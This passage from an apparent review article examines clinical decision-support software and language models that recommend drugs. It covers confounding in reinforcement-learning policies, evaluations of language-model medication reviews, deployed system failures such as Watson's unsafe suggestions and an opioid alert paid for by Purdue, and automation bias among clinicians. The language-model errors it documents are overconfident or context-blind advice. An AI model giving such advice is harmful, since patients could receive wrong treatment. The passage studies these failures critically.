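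Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician's reward to include short-term aims such as adequate blood pressure. Its developers disagreed, pointing to treatments that improved patients' measurements but worsened survival. Beta blockers did the same in the POISE trial. A distant reward such as survival is the right aim, but it makes it hard for a program to work out which of a dozen decisions affected the outcome. In their reply, the developers described the system as a demonstration that was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

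They also found that patients whose doses came close to the program's suggestions had the lowest death rate. Oh, Lee and Park (2022), in *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning*, relied on the same kind of comparison. They trained a program on 14,934 South Koreans, with 108 states and 14 possible treatments, and found fewer complications and lower blood pressure in patients whose prescriptions agreed with its suggestions more often. Confounding could plausibly explain the results of both studies. Patients with a straightforward illness tend to get the usual treatment and do well, while those with complications tend to get something else and do worse. Limiting the treatments a program can choose from can prevent unusual suggestions more reliably than training it can. Oh and colleagues' program could never have suggested a beta blocker,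 because none of the 14 treatments contained one.

### Keeping a model close to what doctors do

Some recent work uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors seldom gave to similar patients, so that a lucky run of four cases no longer makes a treatment rank first. In 2025 Ghasemi and colleagues applied it to registry data on ischemic heart disease to choose between a stent, bypass surgery and treatment without either, but they did not study which drugs to give. In simulations on past patients, the program's strategy had better expected outcomes than the doctors' average decisions. *Advancing cardiovascular care through actionable AI innovation*, a 2025 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Biondi-Zoccai, Mahajan and colleagues, calls that superiority largely hypothetical, because the registry may lack facts that influenced both the choice of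 treatment and the outcome. Conservative Q-learning does not correct for this confounding, which can distort a comparison even between two treatments that doctors use every day.

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, add a demand that the difference from current practice should be easy to explain. They first estimate the doctors' own rule as a set of weights b on facts such as blood pressure and heart rate. Then they look for new weights β that maximize

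V(β) − λ × (|β₁ − b₁| + |β₂ − b₂| + …)

where V is the estimated benefit of following the new rule and λ sets the price of each departure. With a high λ, most of the weights stay exactly where the doctors had them. A clinician could then learn that the program differs from colleagues only in how much it makes of the pulse, say, and could judge whether that is sensible. The authors would permit larger departures in a clinic, where a doctor can try a fairly harmless blood pressure drug and watch the effect, than in intensive care, where a mistake can kill within minutes.

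A program that stays close to what doctors do can still depart from standard practice. Many of the veterans in Derington's study started on a beta blocker without a compelling indication. A program trained to imitate their doctors has many examples of beta blockers given to people like the invented patient, so a penalty on rare treatments would do little to remove the suggestion. Such a penalty would also have kept a program trained on the records of the 1970s from discovering that beta blockers help in heart failure.

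Evaluation of these models is still weak. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, write that earlier studies often used methods that could overfit a policy to one set of records and misjudge its quality. They offer a more careful development procedure and demonstrate it on diuretics for people with sudden breathlessness, again in a simulation on one center's past patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which is mainly about how critical care physicians respond to a program's advice, still estimates the value of that advice from held-out records. It also uses experts' quality scores for the possible treatment combinations. These scores are a useful check because they do not depend on which patients received which treatments, but experts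 will tend to mark down departures from standard practice, including ones that would have helped.

### Telling a mistake from a discovery

Suppose a model keeps suggesting beta blockers for people like the invented patient, and its developers believe it has found a real benefit. To test this, they could select patients from the records who were taking amlodipine, had blood pressure above target and had no known indication for a beta blocker. They would compare those whose doctors added a beta blocker with those whose doctors added an ACE inhibitor, adjusting for age, kidney function and whatever else might have influenced the choice. They would look at strokes, heart attacks and deaths as well as blood pressure. If the beta blocker's advantage disappears once patients with heart disease are excluded, as it would in the invented hospital, the suggestion was probably a product of confounding.

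If the drug still looks better when developers compare similar patients, they can calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain the difference. They may also find almost no similar patients to compare, which would mean that the model's confidence came from patients of a different kind. A careful analysis can discredit a recommendation with fairly little effort, but it can never fully confirm one, because the doctors may have acted on something that nobody recorded.

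A randomized trial removes that doubt because chance, not a doctor's judgment, determines who gets which drug. How large and long the trial must be depends on the outcome it measures. To detect a difference of 3 mmHg in blood pressure, when individual results typically vary by 15 mmHg, a trial needs about 400 people in each group. To detect a difference in strokes, LIFE needed more than 9,000 people and almost five years. Researchers can also test the software itself by randomly assigning some clinics to use it and others to carry on as before, as Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues recommend. Such a trial shows whether patients do better overall when their doctors have the program, but it would have to be very large to show whether a single unusual suggestion, such as the beta blocker, was a good one.

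Research on beta blockers after heart attacks illustrates both stages. In the British records that Dondo and colleagues analyzed, patients who received the drugs were younger and healthier to begin with, so a model that ignored those differences would have shown a survival benefit from the drugs. The apparent benefit disappeared in their adjusted analysis. That result contradicted standard practice but could not on its own have justified changing it. The pooled trials of 2025 then supported the finding for patients whose hearts pump normally, but not for those with a slightly reduced ejection fraction.

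## How language models give drug advice that does not fit the patient

Developers train language models on text, not on patients' outcomes. A model learns to predict the next word in millions of documents, and when asked to review the drugs in a patient's record, it writes its answer the same way, a piece at a time. The 2026 review *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* warns that such output lacks the statistical grounding of a model trained to predict a defined outcome. Unlike the Boston model, a language model can recommend a drug without estimating the patient's outcome on it.

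Because a language model learns from text, it can take into account the extra strokes among patients taking beta blockers, which trial reports and guidelines describe. But it may also repeat older American texts that recommend the drugs as a first choice. More often, the model's advice follows a sound rule that does not apply to the patient, because the record lacks the decisive fact or the model fails to use it.

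### A test on NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such mistakes. It used records from general practices in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. A program turned each record into a dated list of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, hospital stays and measurements such as blood pressure. The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was told to act as an expert clinician, look for interactions, contraindications, wrong doses and missing drugs or tests, and cite evidence for each problem. It also had to propose a specific action and give the probability that the patient needed one. The model generated this probability as text rather than calculating it from counts of past patients.

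The researchers chose 300 patients from a pool of 200,000. A hundred had shown at least one warning sign of unsafe prescribing. Another hundred had shown none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of drugs and contact with their practice. The last hundred had also shown none, and the model had flagged a problem in half of them. The researchers dropped 23 patients because of poor data, and one clinician with experience in drug safety reviewed the remaining 277.

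The most common warning sign was a beta blocker in a patient with asthma, which applied to 2,279 of the 200,000 patients at some point since 2020. This was not always a mistake, as the clinician agreed that something needed to change for only 6 of the 10 such patients in the review.

The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action (100% sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 59 of the 71 patients without such a problem (83.1% specificity). It was much less reliable at identifying what the problem was and what to do about it. It identified every issue correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and in 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right action. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its answers were fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%).

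That percentage makes the drug advice look better than it was, because the correct answer in 59 of the 130 was to change nothing. Among patients who did need a change, the model was fully right in 71 of 206, or 34%. A pharmacist could use the model to find patients whose drugs needed review, but anyone who followed its suggestions would have given incomplete or wrong treatment to about two in three of the patients who needed a change.

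### Five kinds of mistake

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, in 148 patients, into five groups. The largest group, with 51 failures, was confident advice when the patient's record left something uncertain. A 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and heart failure was taking verapamil, which can worsen heart failure, and the model advised stopping it immediately. But the verapamil was probably keeping her heart from racing. The clinician wanted to find out why she was taking it and consider a safer replacement, perhaps with a specialist, before changing anything. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, makes the same criticism of language models in general, that they confidently make things up when they should express uncertainty.

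The instructions may have made this worse. They required decisive action, ruled out vague advice such as "consider", and allowed a referral to a specialist only if the model said what needed to happen. One of their examples of a good answer, for a patient taking verapamil and a beta blocker, began "Stop verapamil immediately". The bad advice closely resembles that example, though a single case can't show that the example caused it.

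In 49 cases the model applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. One patient was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty. The model recommended restarting the aspirin, statin, ACE inhibitor and beta blocker she had stopped nine months earlier. Her diagnoses are indications for a beta blocker, so the suggestion could pass as standard practice, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate end-of-life planning. The model made the opposite mistake with a 41-year-old woman, advising that she stop propranolol because of codes for falls and dizziness, although her record repeatedly mentioned anxiety, a common reason for taking the drug.

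Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British health care works. A 56-year-old woman was prescribed ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, as 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one, but she needed both to make up her dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model made this mistake even though its instructions included a warning that duplicate prescriptions often serve this purpose. In another case, the model urgently recommended insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes because her record listed none. A clinician would realize that she must already be getting it somewhere, most likely from a hospital.

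Two of the 25 factual errors were about blood pressure. In one, a man taking losartan, amlodipine and tamsulosin had falls and low blood pressure. The model wrongly classified tamsulosin as a blood pressure drug, like the other two, and advised stopping it. He would have been taking it for urinary symptoms caused by his prostate. The concern had some basis, because tamsulosin can lower blood pressure when a person stands up, but stopping it would also bring back those symptoms.

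The other patient was a 67-year-old man whose blood pressure had been 140/90 mmHg at a clinic 19 months earlier but was 124/76 at home. The model advised starting ramipril. British guidelines treat home readings as more accurate, and the clinician would not have treated him on these numbers. The record contained both readings, so the error did not come from missing data.

In the last 23 cases, the model recommended an unsafe way of making an appropriate change. A 76-year-old woman with memory problems and constipation was taking amitriptyline, which can aggravate both. The model correctly recommended that her clinicians take her off it, but advised stopping it at once instead of reducing the dose over several weeks. Following the same advice for a beta blocker could cause rebound effects from sudden withdrawal.

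The researchers counted about six failures to handle context for every factual error. The boundary between the two groups is blurred. They classed advising ramipril for the man with normal home readings as a factual error, but advising it for another patient without first arranging home readings as an unsafe process. Even so, more than 60 context failures would have to be reclassified as factual errors before factual errors became the majority. A drug reference would have helped with Monomil XL, a heart drug whose contents the model got wrong in three different ways, but not with the woman near the end of her life.

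### How harmful the mistakes were and how reliable the figures are

A clinician graded the failures by the harm they would probably cause if someone followed the advice unchecked. About 48.3% would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, meaning further treatment or permanent injury. One failure, the advice to stop verapamil, was potentially severe, and none seemed likely to cause a death. The results are mild partly because a medication review mostly concerns drugs that people take for years, so there is often time to notice a mistake, unlike in intensive care.

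The study's main weakness is that its only reviewer, a clinician, judged each patient with the model's answer on the screen, so automation bias may have affected the results. To check, the researchers ran the model ten times on each record and measured how often its verdicts changed. They estimated from this that the model should have agreed with the clinician about whether a patient needed action in 87.8% of cases. The actual figure, for the answers the clinician saw, was 95.7%. The perfect sensitivity is the most doubtful result, because a problem that both the model and the clinician missed would have been counted as no problem.

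The model's advice was also unstable across repeated runs. When it found nothing wrong with a patient the first time, it raised a problem in 37% of later runs on the same record. The quality of its answers also varied, with a patient's best and worst runs differing by an average of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advice was worse for complicated patients, with an average score on the clinician's assessments of 0.83 for people taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

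Some of the failures reflect the limits of the test as much as those of the model. The records contained coded entries but no free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained why a patient was taking verapamil or had stopped a statin. The model could not look up a guideline or ask a question. Stronger models existed at the time, but the secure computers that held the records could not run the largest ones. Newer models have since surpassed the one tested.

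Normand and colleagues compared the original model with three others, using an automated score from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.459, and a smaller version with 20 billion parameters scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.196, and MedGemma, a version of it with extra medical training, scored 0.239. The answer key favored the original model because the researchers built the key from the clinician's comments on that model's answers. Another model would have lost points for finding a real problem that nobody had noticed. The ranking is still plausible, but the size of the gaps is not reliable.

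### Evaluations from 2026

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones, on 1,547 questions drawn from the records of 584 patients at an American hospital. Each question describes the patient and their hospital stay so far, then lists several drugs with doses. Some are the drugs the doctors prescribed at that point. The others would suit the patient if one fact, such as an allergy, were different. The table shows the results for five of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

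| Model | Every choice right | Chosen drugs that were wrong | Right drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 20% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 21% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 24% | 15% |

The share of chosen drugs that were wrong fell by half from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. Google's newer model improved mainly by missing fewer of the right drugs. These error rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the wrong options to be tempting. The test also treats the doctors' prescriptions as correct, so a model gets no credit for choosing a better drug.

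In one mistake that resembles the invented case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose injected labetalol, a beta blocker, for a patient whose blood pressure was high because of alcohol withdrawal. The drug might have lowered the blood pressure, but it would have left the withdrawal untreated. This was an answer to a test question, and no patient received the drug because of it.

In another question, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Chen and colleagues examined 137 mistakes of this kind by two of Google's smaller models. When they repeated the allergy list at the end of the question, the models avoided the listed drugs in 117 of the 137 cases. The allergies had been in the record the first time, but the models failed to use that information when it was far back in a long record. Repeating the list is an easy fix for allergies because everyone knows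 in advance that they matter, but it is harder to know which old entry explains why a patient is taking propranolol.

RxEval counts wrong choices without grading their harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured potential harm. The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, including drugs, tests and referrals, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

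Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, which suggests that looking things up helps more than one would expect from the NHS failures, at least when a doctor has written out the question. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice left out something the patient needed. The grading was strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Suggesting a needless beta blocker would be an error of commission, the rarer kind, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how often models do it.

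One of their cases shows how much the choice of model can matter. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. The newer GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the graders found no error in its answer.

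It is still unclear whether the share of harmful suggestions has fallen. The RxEval results suggest that wrong choices have become less common since GPT-4o, but that little changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues report a range across systems, not a change over time, and it cannot be compared with the NHS harm grades, which apply only to answers that had already failed. Automated grading can also be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a finding that language models acting as judges barely agreed on absolute scores, with a coefficient of 0.042 where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having their grader match each piece of advice to a list that physicians had rated, and the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

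Even better models cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, but software can point out what is missing. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists possible treatments together with the unknown facts that could change the choice. For a 68-year-old patient on continuous oxygen whose cancer had possibly returned, it ranked cautious radiotherapy first, named the tests to do beforehand, and proposed a gentler alternative in case the tests ruled out radiotherapy. In 40 cases, its plans scored 32 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of doctors working without it. The scale gives credit for spelling out such conditions, which the developers designed the system to do, and it does not measure harm. Several of the researchers work for the company involved. For the invented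 patient, a similar system would prompt for information about migraine, tremor and home blood pressure readings before it suggested a beta blocker.

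## Faulty drug advice in systems that clinicians already used

The tests of language models used past records, so no patient took a drug because of them. Clinicians were already using older kinds of clinical decision support when the systems' faults were discovered. Four cases are well documented: a machine that misread heart rhythms, a risk calculator that took wrong facts from patients' records, a cancer program trained on invented patients, and a pain alert that an opioid maker paid for.

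### Heart rhythms that patients did not have

Most modern electrocardiograph machines print a diagnosis beside the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. One possible diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating regularly. Clots can form there and cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting but makes bleeding more likely. They may add a beta blocker or another drug to control the heartbeat. A doctor who accepts the machine's diagnosis therefore has a reason to prescribe these drugs, even though the machine doesn't recommend them.

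In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 electrocardiograms that a computer had labeled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong for 382 of the 1,085 patients. In 92 of them, the doctor who ordered the test did not correct it, and 39 patients received unneeded treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs for heart rhythm. The mistake also led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients.

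Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) later studied the same error in Swedish general practice, in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. They checked the software's readings from 31 health centers over six months of 2016. The software had reported atrial fibrillation, or the related rhythm atrial flutter, in 988 patients, and 89 of them had neither. The most common cause of the error was extra heartbeats, which make the pulse irregular. The records contained the doctor's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. The doctor had corrected the software in 41 of these and accepted its diagnosis in 36. Twelve patients wrongly started an anticoagulant, one received digoxin, which slows the heart, and one received a beta blocker.

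The patient on the beta blocker closely resembles the invented case, although here the software suggested a diagnosis and the doctor chose the drug. The researchers counted a treatment only if the patient had no other reason for it. Anyone who read "atrial fibrillation" in the record would have considered the prescription standard.

Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the twelve patients on anticoagulants, but twelve patients are too few to show much about the risk. At the rate they cite, 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds a year per 100 people on these drugs, twelve people would be expected to have at most about 0.5 major bleeds in a full year. The documented harm was needless drugs, tests and referrals, including ten patients sent to an emergency department. The records showed a corrected diagnosis for only five of the twelve, and the others may have kept taking the drug.

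Doctors in the Swedish clinics corrected 53% of the errors. Hospital doctors corrected 76% in Bogun's study and 85% in *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). Skill at reading tracings probably explains much of the gap. In nine of the Swedish cases someone consulted a cardiologist, whose reading corrected the diagnosis every time.

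The machines also miss atrial fibrillation, and a doctor who relies on them can then make an omission error. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes several patients who went untreated for years because the machine had reported a normal rhythm. A 71-year-old man's tracing at a routine checkup clearly showed atrial fibrillation, but the machine reported a different abnormality, and the only plan was to see him again in a year.

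### A risk score built on the wrong facts

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and British general practitioners use it to decide whether to offer a statin to lower cholesterol. SystmOne, a record system made by TPP, had a built-in version that filled in the patient's details automatically. Records store diagnoses as codes, which the calculator has to match to its own list of risk factors. In April 2016 TPP found errors in that matching, which meant that scores going back to 2009 could be too high or too low.

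TPP estimated that the fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), described "a limited number of patients" and a low risk. These accounts are compatible because most of the errors seem to have been small, and a small error matters only near a threshold. NICE recommended offering a statin when the risk was above 10% and lifestyle changes had not helped enough. A patient with a true risk of 10.5% but a displayed risk of 9.5% would not have received the offer. The score also affected blood pressure treatment, since NICE recommended drugs for people with mildly raised pressure if their ten-year risk was above 20%.

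In a letter to practices on behalf of NHS England, *In full*, Geddes set out which patients to review first. The first groups were people not taking a statin whose risk score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and people with a condition that called for a statin whatever their score. Patients already on a statin whose new score was below 10% were harder to advise. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, which is used to calculate the score, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without the drug. Geddes suggested that they could continue the statin, or stop and have their score recalculated every year.

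It is not clear how often the fault changed a prescription. The magazine Pulse reported that practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients per partner who might need to start or stop a statin. Being on the list did not prove that the doctor had made the wrong decision years before, because the new scores used current data and a patient could have crossed a threshold simply by growing older.

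The regulator also did not count any heart attacks or strokes. It based its assessment of low risk on clinical advice, and the harm would have been very hard to trace. Suppose the fault had left 1,000 people without a statin, each with a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and the drug would have lowered that risk by a quarter. Over those ten years, 120 of them would have a heart attack or stroke instead of 90, and no doctor could tell which 30 events the drug would have prevented.

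### Watson's advice for a patient who was bleeding

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as a program that recommended cancer treatments. In 2017 its deputy chief health officer gave internal presentations that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) made the presentations public. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug's label includes a warning about severe or fatal hemorrhage and an instruction not to give it to patients with serious bleeding.

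The man was probably not a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer center that trained the program with IBM, said it believed the recommendation came from a test of the system. The center stood to benefit from that explanation, but the documents also contained no mention of harm to any patient. STAT describes only this example in detail, so it is unknown whether the other unsafe suggestions concerned real people.

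According to the presentations, the faulty advice came from the way the program was trained. Doctors at the center had invented the training cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type. The Boston blood pressure model, by comparison, drew on more than 42,000 real patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that invented cases can reflect current treatments, while old records preserve old ones. That is reasonable, since a program trained on heart attack patients from 2010 would recommend beta blockers for nearly everyone. But a program trained on a few doctors' invented cases learns those doctors' preferences, and 635 lung cancer cases may easily include no patients with severe bleeding.

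Some of the advice also departed from American cancer guidelines, partly because Memorial Sloan Kettering read the evidence unconventionally, according to one presentation. A specialist center can have good reasons to differ from a guideline, but IBM would have had to study how patients fared to find out whether this one did. IBM and its partners instead published studies of how often Watson agreed with oncologists, and another presentation included an admission that the design of these studies made unfavorable results unlikely. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT that it cared little about agreement and wanted to know whether the program would challenge doctors' thinking.

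Many doctors seem to have noticed the problems. Customers complained, and a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the staff could not use the product for most cases. There is no documented case of a doctor giving a patient one of the unsafe treatments. IBM said in 2018 that it had released 11 updates in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

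Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical record software and earned money from drug companies, partly by creating alerts for them. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted taking payment for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, strong painkillers that act over many hours. The contract was worth $959,700. The department later named the client as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty to charges that covered these payments.

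The alert prompted doctors to record a pain score. If the scores stayed at 4 or more out of 10, or the patient had chronic pain, it prompted them to go through a questionnaire and then make a treatment plan. A menu listed the options alphabetically, from skin creams and biofeedback to surgery, with short-acting and extended-release opioids in one entry. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) observed that the alert would have seemed innocuous enough to a doctor.

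The menu was wrong because it presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer treatments. In March 2016, four months before the alert went live, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain. If a patient did need an opioid, the doctor was to start with a short-acting one and reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain. The alert offered extended-release drugs for patients with moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read the guideline while designing the alert but left out its recommendations.

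The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion withdrew it in the spring of 2019. The company admitted that providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In its criminal charge, the US Department of Justice (2020) estimated that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but the admitted facts do not include that figure. The estimate depends on how well the two groups of providers match, because doctors who treat more pain would prescribe more opioids with or without an alert. Laine and Doctor (2020) report in *Without oversight, electronic prescribing can harm patients* that more than 140,000 patients were prescribed opioids after an alert, but some of them would have received the drugs anyway.

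The two companies also presented a poster that seemed to show the opposite. The share of doctors' recorded treatment plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% to 20.2%. However, the alert led doctors to record thousands more plans a month. If the number of plans had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with opioids would have risen from 331 to 404 even as their share fell. The poster contained no analysis of the prescriptions themselves.

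Purdue had reason to stop the alert after a meeting in December 2016, when Practice Fusion reported from its own data that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Confounding by indication could explain that result, because doctors tend to give these drugs to the patients in the worst pain. But the same presentation described a general shift from short-acting to extended-release opioids. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert, but it ran for more than two years longer.

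The facts Practice Fusion admitted concern prescriptions and do not identify anyone who became addicted or died. Extended-release opioids carry a greater risk of overdose, so tens of thousands of extra prescriptions would very probably have injured some people, but nobody has documented who they were. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company's payment also settled civil claims about 13 other sponsored alerts. Those claims remain allegations. The agreement requires an independent body to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion puts it into use.

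### What a clinician could have noticed

Watson's suggestion was the easiest to catch, because an oncologist would know that the patient was bleeding and that bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding. A misread electrocardiogram is harder to catch, even though the evidence against the diagnosis is on the same sheet of paper. Some of the false readings in Sweden were difficult to spot, and a general practitioner may need a cardiologist's help.

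A doctor could have judged that an extended-release opioid was wrong for a patient, but had no way to see that Purdue's marketing staff had helped design the menu. Doctors already inclined to prescribe the drug would have found nothing on the screen to make them reconsider. The alert did what its sponsor wanted, so better engineering would not have solved this problem.

The QRISK2 fault was very hard to notice during a consultation, because nobody can combine a dozen risk factors in their head and see that a score of 9.5% should be 10.5%. A doctor who cleared the calculator and typed in the facts by hand would have got the right score, but had no reason to do so when the software had already filled them in. But a doctor could have ignored a low score for a patient with a condition such as type 1 diabetes or existing heart disease, because these patients count as high-risk without any calculation.

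TPP was in a better position to find the fault. It could have compared its calculator's results for a sample of patients with those from the online version, which worked correctly. Practice Fusion likewise had prescribing data from across its network, whereas each provider could see only their own patients. Its alert had reached 97,000 providers by the end of November 2016.

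## Why clinicians accept wrong advice and how acceptance is measured

Some of the Swedish doctors who accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation probably could not read the ECG well enough to object. But people also follow a machine when they have good evidence that it is wrong, and psychologists first studied this in flight simulators.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier's research group watched pilots use an automated aid in simulated flights and named the resulting mistakes "automation bias". *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how Linda Skitka's group found the same mistakes in students. The researchers told the students that all the instruments were completely reliable except the aid. Students with a reliable aid did better than those without one, but students with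 an unreliable aid did worse, and many followed it when the other instruments contradicted it.

The early studies differed on whether omission or commission errors were more common. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), cites one of Mosier's aviation studies, with a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors, and two of Skitka's, with more commission errors than omission errors. In medicine, which error is more common probably depends on whether the software issues alerts or suggests treatments.

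### Why a clinician might accept the beta blocker

The simplest explanation is that accepting advice saves effort. To choose a second drug for the invented patient, a clinician would normally compare several classes. Once the software has named a beta blocker, the clinician may ask only whether it is safe. The patient has a pulse of 72 and no asthma, so the drug seems safe, and the clinician may accept it without asking whether another would be better. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, quotes Skitka's argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or use all they have.

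A clinician may also treat the machine as an authority. Goddard cites experiments in which people tended to trust an automated aid over a human one, and relied more on an aid presented as an expert. The clinician might notice that a beta blocker is an odd choice but assume the software has found something in the record. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, describes a real mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem in the ordering software. The nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match a handwritten entry on the medication record, and trusted the screen.

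That nurse saw the contradiction, but in other cases advice seems to make clinicians less attentive to contrary facts. A clinician may read a list of diagnoses that doesn't include heart disease and not notice that it is missing. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians who accept a system's guidance can stop looking for evidence to confirm it, reportedly most often when the system classifies a case as normal.

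Shared responsibility is another possible cause. The clinician may assume that the hospital tested the software and that a pharmacist will check the prescription, while the pharmacist assumes that the clinician had a reason for it. In a flight simulation cited by *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Each person may have left the checking to the other, or the aid may have misled both in the same way. Goddard found mixed evidence on accountability. Two studies reduced the bias by making people answerable for their decisions, while a third found that only people's own sense of accountability mattered.

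Finally, checking takes time. Suppose a clinician receives 30 suggestions a day, one in 50 is wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take an hour and a half a day and catch about three mistakes in a five-day week. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that people often know an aid is unreliable and depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other work. On this account, the clinician who approves the beta blocker knows the software can be wrong and has decided, perhaps wrongly, to spend the time on something else.

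All five causes lead to the same prescription, and most experiments record the decision but not the reason for it, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A complacent clinician might sign a batch of prescriptions without opening the records, while one with automation bias might open a patient's record, read the suggestion and adopt it without weighing the alternatives.

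Alberdi and colleagues object that attributing errors to "complacency" blames the user and can hide the real cause. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found that it worsened some readers' decisions on some cases. Complacency could not explain these errors, and the software could have this effect even on readers who said they mistrusted it.

Anchoring is the pull of whatever information comes first, from any source. A cardiologist's letter that suggested a beta blocker could anchor a doctor just as software can. When the decision is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

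weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 50 mg of metoprolol to a patient who needs it, the software suggests 100 mg, and the doctor settles on 75 mg. The weight of advice is 25/50, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it. This measure does not work for the choice of whether to add a beta blocker at all, because that choice has no halfway point.

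Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research suggesting that a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice, is generally rational when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way. However, software and a doctor who read the same record are not fully independent, because one wrong entry can mislead both.

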